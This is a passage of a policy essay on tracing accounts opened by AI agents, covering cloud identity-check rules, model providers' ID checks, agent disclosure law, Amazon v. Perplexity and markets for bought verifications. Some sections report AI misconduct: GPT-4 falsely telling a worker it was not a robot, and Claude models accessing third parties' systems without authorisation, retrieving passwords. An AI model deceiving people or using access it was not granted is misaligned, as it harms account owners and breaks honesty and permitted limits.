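In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have covered far more customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), built on two presidential orders, one from 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from 2023 about AI. The department complained that attackers could rent a server, use it, and move to another before investigators identified them.

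The identity checks applied however little computing a customer used. They covered free trials, proxy services that relay a customer's traffic, and virtual private servers, which are parts of a physical machine that anyone can rent cheaply. Companies that only register domain names were exempt.

Providers would have collected every applicant's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would have had to verify these details only for foreign customers, including foreigners who controlled a company or owned at least a quarter of it. Each provider could have chosen its own method, with or without documents, as long as it led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

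The proposal would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run the same checks. If there was evidence that a reseller wasn't doing so, its supplier would have had to drop it within 30 days. Separately, providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The rule has not taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

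### US law in late 2026

American policy has since focused on keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added to the government's know-your-customer guidance a warning sign about cloud companies that help certain foreign-owned businesses train powerful models (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the text). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026, new conditions for selling some advanced chips to China required the buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

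The newest measure took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one system count together, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

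The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round chip export limits. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their biggest customers, but none to look closely at small ones.

Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences and impose penalties. The bureau has not traditionally treated cloud computing as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee,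 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had still not become law on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published endorsements of it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

### Why these schemes miss most agents

When an AI agent opens accounts, the program that operates its browser needs very little computing power and can run on a laptop or a cheap server. At $20 a month, it would take over 200,000 years of server rental to equal the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The model that directs the agent needs far more powerful chips, but these are usually in a data centre that an AI company owns or rents. A cloud provider that checked only its largest customers would therefore collect detailed information about the AI company but none about the person using the agent.

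| Measure | Whose identity matters | Amount of computing that triggers it | Would it cover an agent on a $20 server? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal for compute providers | Any customer above the threshold | About as much as GPT-4's training | No | Proposal only |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Foreign customers | None | Yes, if the customer is foreign | Not finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | For the department to decide | For the department to decide | Probably not, since it aims at controlled technology | Passed the House |
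| November 2026 chip rule | Companies tied to China and other listed countries | About 760 H100 chips | No | In force |

Egan and Heim wrote about the development of AI models. They mention the computing needed to run models only as a possible subject for later policy. They also expected most customers to be either far above the threshold or far below it. Nearly everyone with a personal agent would be far below it.

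The 2024 proposal was aimed at hackers and came before most consumer agents, but it would have been the most useful for attributing accounts. It covered small servers and proxies, and it would have recorded the IP addresses from which people managed them. But it would not have required any check on an American who used a false name. It also would not have covered an agent running on its owner's laptop, because the owner rents no infrastructure.

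A cloud scheme would help much with agents only if it dropped the computing threshold, verified domestic customers as well as foreign ones, and kept records of who was renting each server address at any given time. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, which would meet some of these conditions by giving every cloud account a light check and the largest customers a detailed one. In a footnote, they also worry about an AI system that tries to acquire more computing for itself, perhaps to make copies, and say that buyers of computing should have to be legitimate legal entities. They are still concerned with dangerous AI rather than abuses such as fake reviews and ticket touting. Nobody prominent seems to have argued yet for universal cloud checks as a way to attribute ordinary web accounts.

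### Document checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that sell access to AI models are closer to the agent, because they have an account for whoever pays for the model and process the instructions the agent receives. Some have begun to check identities before any law requires it.

OpenAI introduced Verified Organization in April 2025 for businesses and developers who wanted its more advanced models (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025)). According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may now ask for an identity check, a business check or both before it allows access to certain products, features or models. The identity check requires a physical government-issued document and sometimes a selfie. The business check can involve tax and registration records, and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the business.

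OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, which resembles the limit in a personhood credential. If OpenAI bans a verified customer, that person can't simply verify a second account with the same passport. But customers who fail the check, or never take it, keep the access they already have. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company occasionally asks ordinary users for identification and makes no exceptions when it does.

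Anthropic followed in April 2026, when it began asking some customers for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and a live selfie, which the company Persona collects. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported at the time that this worried some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks apply only to "a few use cases", and prompts may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or as part of checks against abuse. A later version of the page added checks on businesses, which must give a legal name, address and registration number.

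These checks are stronger than asking for an email address or a payment card, which Google Cloud asks for when people claim its free credits. They still leave many customers unverified. Someone who only wants an agent to fill in sign-up forms may never use a feature that triggers a check, since form-filling is hardly an advanced capability any more.

An identity check may also leave no traceable record. To confirm that a user is an adult, Anthropic uses Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document straight after the check and passes on only whether the person passed (Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*). This protects privacy, but nobody could later use the result to find out who ran an agent.

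### From an abusive account to a name

Suppose that a tout uses a hosted agent to open thirty accounts on a ticket site, and that the agent's operator signs its requests and has checked the tout's passport. The site could trace him roughly like this:

1. The site keeps the signature, time and page address of each request. The signature tells it which operator to contact.
2. The site sends these details to the operator, which searches its logs for the sessions that made the requests and finds the customer account behind them.
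3. The operator decides whether the customer broke its rules. If so, it can close his account without telling the site who he is.
4. If the site wants his name, for instance to sue him, it asks a court to order the operator to disclose it.

Most cases would probably end at the third step, because few businesses will go to court over concert tickets or a fake review. Even then, the passport makes the ban harder to escape if the operator, like OpenAI, allows only one verified account per person, and the ticket site never has to see it.

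Anthropic says it shares verification data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. In the United States, a business that doesn't know who harmed it can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the provider. Judges often want evidence of a genuine claim before allowing this. Police can generally obtain basic account details with a subpoena, but need a warrant to read private communications. It is less settled how communications law applies to conversations with an AI model.

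The process is slower when the provider is in another country, because investigators may need help from its government. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that before restricting customers from a particular country, it would consider, among other things, whether a legal assistance treaty existed and how well it had worked.

Tracing is harder when the tout runs the agent program on a rented server and sends its questions to a commercial model. The ticket site can trace the server's address to the cloud company, but it can't see which model the agent used, so it has no obvious way to find the AI company that has the tout's passport on file. In theory it could ask every large model provider whether a customer's agent filled in a particular form at 14:32, but a court is unlikely to approve such a broad search. The instance identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed would help if the agent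 carried one issued by the model provider.

Even a successful search only identifies the account holder. Attackers may have stolen the account or hijacked the agent, in which case the provider's logs of what the user asked for could be more useful than the account holder's passport.

### Open-weight models

Model providers' records do not help if an agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine, because this requires no account. If the owner connects from home, the website may have only the household's IP address.

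Identity checks by cloud providers could still catch some people who run open models. The largest of these models need several expensive processors to run at a useful speed, so someone who wanted thousands of agents working at once would probably have to rent computers, and the provider could check who they were. The checks are less likely to catch the ticket tout, who can open accounts one after another on a home computer. If each account takes ten minutes, he can open thirty in five hours.

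Open models are often less capable, as the open-weight GLM-4.6V was in Zhang and colleagues' CAPTCHA tests. This might also help, but an agent doesn't need the best model to fill in a form, and a mediocre one will often get past a puzzle if the site allows several attempts.

Egan and Heim accept a similar limit in their own scheme. Some models that need little computing already raised concerns about weapons and cyberattacks in 2023, but Egan and Heim would leave those risks to other safeguards because they thought monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

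How well these checks work against abusive accounts depends on how many abusers are willing to switch to models without them. Many people who misuse agents are presumably careless or opportunistic and will use the most convenient product, so checks at the large providers could deter or identify them. But someone who plans to open accounts for fraud has a good reason to choose an open model from the start, and stricter checks elsewhere strengthen that reason. Providers' records would therefore be least complete for the people services most want to find.

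### Providers abroad, resellers and small customers

Customers can also avoid identity checks by using foreign providers. When the Commerce Department first asked for views in 2021, some respondents warned that customers would move to cloud companies based in other countries, and others warned that skilled attackers would avoid the checks anyway. The 2024 proposal did not cover even the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

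Egan and Heim answer that the United States can persuade its allies to adopt similar checks, and could eventually threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that refuse. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Most belong to leading American technology companies. This argument is persuasive for training, which needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, but not for agents. A provider can host an agent on a few old servers, so a threat to withhold advanced chips would have little effect on such a provider.

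Resale weakens the link between the record and the user. In 2026, the identity company Okta found services that pass customers' requests to AI models through pools of other accounts, some probably opened under false pretences. A provider that investigates may therefore find only the reseller. The Commerce proposal addressed this by requiring resellers to run checks themselves, which could work for a registered business that risks losing its contract, but an underground seller would ignore the requirement.

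The burden on smaller businesses and customers is a stronger objection. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the Commerce proposal had no "coherent and rational scope" and gave providers too little guidance on what would count as compliance. It also argued that the rule misjudged which companies have access to customer information, and that the government should first promote industry programmes against abuse.

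The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which the department thought unlikely. About 99% of those resellers have 500 employees or fewer. The department said that each company could design checks to suit its size and risks, and that small resellers could adopt their supplier's programme. It also decided against requiring national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

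Egan and Heim's simpler reply is that their scheme would affect only a few providers and customers, all of them rich enough to cope. But that reply depends on the same threshold that makes the scheme miss agents. A check on everyone who rents a small server would reach students, hobbyists and one-person companies, and would create many more identity records to protect. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, which gives some idea of what universal checks can cost. Cloud checks would be much narrower and should cost far less, though nobody seems to have a good estimate.

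Model providers currently limit the burden of identity checks by verifying only some customers. People without a suitable document can still use OpenAI's less restricted products, which is fairer than barring them from every product, but the company then has no verified name to give if one of their agents misbehaves.

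## Do agents declare themselves, and must they?

A ticket site can trace a tout through his agent's operator only if the agent's requests identify that operator. Signatures, agent identifiers and delegation tokens likewise help only when agents carry them. Supporters of these methods expect honest operators to identify their agents once services reward them for it. Sceptics reply that most agents don't identify themselves now, and that services may block those that do.

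An agent can declare itself to a person, for instance when it writes to a shop's support desk, or to a website, by putting its name or a signature in each request. Disclosure laws mostly protect people, but a service that manages accounts usually needs its software to receive the declaration.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The best count is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or anyone else, that the agent is an AI.

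Seven of the 30 agents had a published, stable user-agent string (the short text a program uses to identify itself to a website) and a published list of network addresses. A site needs that list to verify that the string is genuine. Six agents explicitly used a string like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

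These counts reflect what companies have documented, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents on websites. An agent with no documented practice may still identify itself. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work, and these platforms generally leave disclosure to the business. Many agents built this way probably never open an account on a public website.

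The six agents that look like Chrome may not be deliberately disguised either, because an agent running in its user's browser looks like that user by default. But the result for a website is the same whether the operator disguised the agent on purpose or just didn't label it.

A company can also label some of its software and not the rest. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes the strings that identify two of its programs, but Staufer and colleagues cite evidence from Cloudflare that it used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone, and so need not obey the robots.txt rules that sites write for crawlers.

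The count predates Muse and Dots, and the evidence on Muse so far isn't encouraging. Muse didn't declare itself when Loosemore had a friend send it to a test website, and Amazon has complained that it doesn't declare itself when it visits Amazon's shop.

### What agents have done when they met a barrier

The best-known case of an AI model denying that it was an AI comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested the model for OpenAI, reported that GPT-4 asked a hired worker for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the test, and the model is now outdated, so the case shows that such lies were possible early on but not how common they are today.

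In more recent accounts, agents say they want to be recognised. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described autonomous AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender said its task was to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours without borrowing its operator's identity, defeating identity checks or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

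One AI agent reported that identity checks never stopped it in twenty hours, because other barriers stopped it first. It said CAPTCHAs kept it out of several forums, GitHub refused its network address, and one forum deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment services would have taken too long to release any money. The agent said it announced that it was an AI in the first line of every post, and that this made no difference: "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled."

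That complaint is partly right, because a CAPTCHA or an address filter acts before anyone reads a post, so declaring itself in the first line can't help an agent get past. But the sender always declared itself, so it had no undeclared visits to compare with. The claim that there is no channel is also too strong. An operator can sign its agent's requests, although a small forum is unlikely to check the signature.

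The second sender had surveyed sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of the 257 sites that required a written application, eight included an instruction aimed at software, to make AI applicants reveal themselves. One of those forms also said that the site would reject AI-generated applications, so an agent that declared itself there would be refused. The sender noted that the trick catches only naive models.

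Neither email is strong evidence. A reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, and Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that both emails read like AI writing.

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, had the same problem on a much larger scale. People could read it, but only AI agents were supposed to post. At first the forum had no way to check whether a poster was an agent, and a *Wired* journalist managed to post there. In February it added a puzzle that a language model should solve faster than a person can, but a person can ask a model for the answer. Security researchers found that the forum's 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each.

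People posed as agents on Moltbook because they had something to gain, if only amusement or publicity. If shops treated declared agents better, some ordinary bots would presumably claim to be agents from a reputable company, so the shops would need a signature or some other proof.

Agents have also used other people's credentials, though in circumstances that provide little evidence about their honesty at sign-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a follow-up in September added a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The threat-monitoring site OffSeq reports that the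 model retrieved stored passwords and changed account settings.

Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. An agent that believes a website is fake has no obvious reason to tell the website's owner anything. The January case does show that an agent can end up using an account without permission from the account's owner or the service, and a rule requiring agents to declare themselves would be a poor safeguard against that.

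### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The fullest argument about whether agents must identify themselves is in an American court case between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and find and buy products. According to PPC Land, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a formal demand on 31 October. Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was doing the shopping (Bloomberg, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

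Amazon's main argument is about security. Agents like Comet act inside private, password-protected accounts, so Amazon wants them all to "transparently identify themselves" (complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork). In its October letter, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also said that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

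Perplexity answered that Comet acts for customers who have given it access to their accounts, and that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Search Engine Journal). Perplexity also called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

Amazon has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account. That alone doesn't justify refusing an agent that has identified itself, and Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools. Perplexity argues that customers have a right to send an assistant, but that right doesn't explain why the shop shouldn't know about it. Perplexity probably left out the user-agent string because it would have let Amazon block the assistant.

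### Who "accesses" the shop

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued, though she had earlier called it a close decision. She relied on a case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. The appeals court in that case held that users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

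Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the opinion. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. It reasoned roughly as follows:

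1. To access a computer means to gain entry to it.
2. Comet runs on the customer's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
3. The law applies to people and companies. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that gains entry.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't.

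The court also worried that, under Amazon's reading, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this. The court added that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, and it rejected the claim under California's similar law for the same reason as the federal claim.

Two civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged this result, asking the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). Amazon told the court that the ruling had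 weakened website owners' power to set terms for agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The court decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whether Perplexity had permission, or whether an agent may pass as an ordinary browser. Smith noted that the two companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's string after Amazon first blocked it. The court also left open other kinds of claim, and said that different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant might change the result.

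Where the agent runs could make a difference. Muse and Dots use browsers in their operators' data centres, so the operator's computers do communicate directly with the shop's. The second step of the court's reasoning therefore wouldn't apply to them, at least not in the same form. A court might still decide that the customer is the one who gains entry, but Meta and OpenAI can't safely assume that a ruling about Comet protects them.

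### From hacking law to contract

In a footnote, Smith pointed out that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon soon tried this, filing a revised complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The new complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

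Amazon had begun to block Muse the evening before, less than two weeks after Meta launched it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, that it seems to store customers' login details, and that it bypasses personalised shopping pages. Meta's launch announcement said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage.

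Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should let a restaurant decide whether to take part. The comparison suits Amazon's commercial argument, since shops normally choose which businesses they work with. It fits less well if Muse is more like a friend picking up a meal for the customer. The restaurant can refuse to serve the friend too, but few people would expect the friend to say that the meal is for someone else.

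Contract law gives Amazon a more direct way to require disclosure, because a website can write that duty into its terms. Customers agree to those terms when they open an account, but the company behind their agent may not have agreed to any. Amazon would therefore have an easier case against a customer than against Perplexity, but it has little interest in suing people who are trying to buy things. It is more likely to suspend their accounts, which it can do without going to court.

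### Laws about telling people

Two well-known disclosure laws are already in force, but neither was written for AI agents that sign up for accounts. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Companies must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A large company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

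If a customer's agent argues about a refund with a member of staff, Article 50 probably applies, and the agent's provider should make sure the employee knows they are dealing with an AI. If the agent fills in a form that only software reads, there is nobody to inform. The case is less clear when an agent applies to join a forum where volunteers read each application.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead another person in California about its artificial identity. It applies only when the aim is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Someone who discloses the bot isn't liable. The law would cover a network of bots posing as customers to praise a product. An agent that places a genuine order doesn't deceive the shop about the order, even if it looks like a person, so the law doesn't appear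 to cover it.

The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automated. The account of a customer who usually shops for herself and occasionally uses an agent may therefore not count as a bot.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | To whom | Status | Agent filling in an automated sign-up form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems | People who interact with the system | In force | Probably not covered |
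| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | The person they would deceive | In force | Rarely covered |
| A website's own terms | Customers, and perhaps their agents' operators | The website | Depends on the contract | Covered if the terms say so |
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody, since it is voluntary | The website | Draft standard | Only if the operator signs |

None of these creates a general legal duty to tell a website that a visitor is an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that governments may need to require more. A law requiring operators to sign their agents' requests would at least reach the large companies, but it would do much less about someone who runs an open-weight model at home. It might also cover harmless visitors, such as the price-checking bot that Consumer Reports would need to keep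 anonymous.

### Whether it pays to declare

If no law requires agents to declare themselves, an operator will compare the results of declaring and hiding. Suppose a completed visit is worth *V* to the operator. A shop refuses a share *b* of declared agents and catches a share *d* of undeclared ones, and each time it catches one the operator loses *L*, for example through a suspended account or legal costs. An average visit earns (1 − *b*)*V* if the agent declares itself and (1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* if it hides, so declaring pays better if *L* is greater than *V*(*b* − *d*)/*d*.

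With invented figures and a visit worth $1, the loss needed to make declaring worthwhile varies a great deal.

| Declared agents refused | Undeclared agents caught | Loss per catch that makes declaring pay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | More than $3.00 |
| 80% | 60% | More than $0.33 |
| 30% | 20% | More than $0.50 |
| 10% | 20% | None needed |

A shop can therefore encourage honesty by detecting more hidden agents, punishing them more severely or admitting more of those that declare themselves. Only the last doesn't require the shop to catch hidden agents. But it doesn't help a shop that wants no agents at all, perhaps because they ignore its adverts.

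Operators have reasons not to declare their agents, since declared agents can be turned away. Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file to turn away ChatGPT-User, a program that fetches live information for ChatGPT's users under its own name. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* pointed out that the file isn't legally binding, so the bots it names can ignore it. Such a rule stops only programs that identify themselves and obey it. Cloudflare's free controls, too, probably blocked Manus because it identified itself.

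Not declaring an agent also has drawbacks, which depend on the kind of agent. Perplexity has been fighting a lawsuit for about a year, although it won the appeal, and Amazon's staff had to spend many hours on tools to detect and block Comet. Muse didn't declare itself but still lost access to Amazon within a fortnight. Amazon hasn't explained how it recognised Muse, but hosted agents are generally easier to detect than those in a customer's own browser. Operators of hosted agents therefore gain less from not declaring them, and can also sign their requests most easily.

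Supporters of identifiers can fairly say that nobody has yet tried their proposal under good conditions, in which many websites reward agents that declare themselves. But the sceptics better explain what operators do today. When a big shop demands identification and then blocks the agents that provide it, operators have a reason not to identify their agents.

### What would settle it

The Index's counts would be much more informative if somebody checked them against how agents actually behave. The researchers who built test websites to study detection could send today's most popular agents to a similar site and record which ones give a name, which sign their requests and which look like ordinary browsers. A missing signature is stronger evidence that a visitor is not an agent when a larger share of agents sign.

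A second experiment would test whether agents benefit from declaring themselves. Researchers could send the same agent to several hundred consenting websites, sometimes with a valid signature and sometimes without, and compare how often it completes a sign-up. The first email to Schneier lacked this comparison. If signed visits succeed less often, appeals to operators' good conduct are unlikely to achieve much.

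Settling the legal question will require a ruling on Amazon's contract claims, and probably a separate case about a hosted agent. If a court holds an operator to a website's terms after the website has told it to identify its agents, each site will be able to impose that duty through its own terms. If the terms bind only customers, a site's main remedy will be to suspend customers' accounts, even though it wants to sell to them.

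## Can a credential be lent, rented or sold?

Passport checks and personhood credentials both verify a person at enrolment and then rely on the credential staying with that person. Supporters think such checks can work even if some holders are dishonest, because they expect that buying credentials from thousands of real people would cost more than most abuse earns. Critics answer that some holders are poor enough to sell cheaply.

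### Phone verifications

The best price data are for a fairly weak check, the code sent by text message. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell the use of a phone number for a single sign-up, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records their prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that presents the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

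The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* identifies 17 vendors, ranks them by web traffic and selects a few of the busiest that publish both prices and stock. It weights the average price by stock, so an offer of 10,000 verifications counts for more than an offer of ten. The platforms covered include OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, so the market also reaches companies that supply AI agents with models and servers.

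In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.12 for Amazon and $0.08 for Shopify.

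Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but not for the other six platforms the researchers examined. They attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers tied to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which mean that anyone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers would not notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

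This suggests that strict rules in one country give little protection to a service that accepts numbers from everywhere, because buyers can go to the country where numbers are cheapest. The same would presumably apply to a service that accepted personhood credentials from any country.

These prices are for receiving one code, not for a working account, let alone one with a checked identity. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. If each attempt cost the American average of 26 cents, each successful verification would cost about $1.24 with the first provider and 29 cents or less with the second.

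### Ready-made accounts

Researchers have studied the wider trade in fake engagement for years. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, and the Ukrainian company Singularex mapped the market for fake clicks, likes and shares after the trade had become a political issue. A 2022 study found that €10 bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments.

The centre now tests the platforms regularly. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) compared prices for fake accounts on three markets. They also bought likes, comments and other engagement, traced it to about 30,000 accounts, and checked five weeks later how many the platforms had removed. The last column below shows the price divided by the share of accounts that survived.

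| Platform | Price per account, euro cents | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account, euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,790 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the accounts priced were not the ones checked. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price partly as a sign that a platform works hard to stop fake sign-ups. That fits VKontakte, a Russian social network, but not X, which removed 82% of the accounts although new ones cost almost nothing. The purchase price leaves out the cost of replacing accounts that a platform removes.

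Removal can also come too late, since an account that lasts a week may already have earned back its price. About 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte was still there after four weeks, because likes and comments often outlasted the accounts that had posted them.

All these accounts are cheap because the checks behind them are weak. The security firm DomainTools reports in *Account Farmers and Sellers* that sellers also offer accounts that have already passed an identity check. Prices for those accounts would be better evidence about passports and personhood credentials, but no public index seems to track them.

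### Rented access to AI models

A seller can also keep an account and let other people use it. Okta found more than half a dozen services offering access to AI models at 70–90% below subscription prices, and considers these a fraction of the market. Two of them accidentally revealed that they had fewer than 1,000 users each. Okta says that Chinese-language sellers appear to outnumber English-language ones and to operate on a much larger scale.

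Some of the demand comes from low prices, and some comes from restrictions, because many people in China can't buy access to American models directly. An identity check that keeps out a whole country therefore creates customers for anyone who can pass it and resell access.

Buyers also take risks. The seller can read everything they send to the model, may secretly supply a cheaper model, and may disappear when the provider closes the account. One seller Okta contacted offered an account with an AI video service for $40, but had a history of cheating customers. Buyers can't easily complain to the police, so fraud by sellers adds a hidden cost to the advertised price. The risk of fraud probably deters casual customers more than professional abusers, who can find a supplier they trust.

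### Sales of World IDs

World ID provides the best evidence so far on whether people will sell a personhood credential. In May 2023, before the project launched its currency, a Chinese news site reported that people in China, who couldn't join, were buying verifications from people in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The company behind World ID acknowledged "a few hundred instances", according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023).

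Early reports said people were selling iris scans. The company told Gizmodo that they had sold verified World IDs, which went to a third party's app, and not the scans (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder's Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*). The difference matters to the seller, who can't replace an iris, but much less to a website that wants one account per person, since the wrong person holds the credential either way.

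More than 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so 300 sales would have been about 0.02% of the total. But the company could count only the sales it had noticed, and apart from the promised currency, people had little reason to buy a World ID because it was of use on few services.

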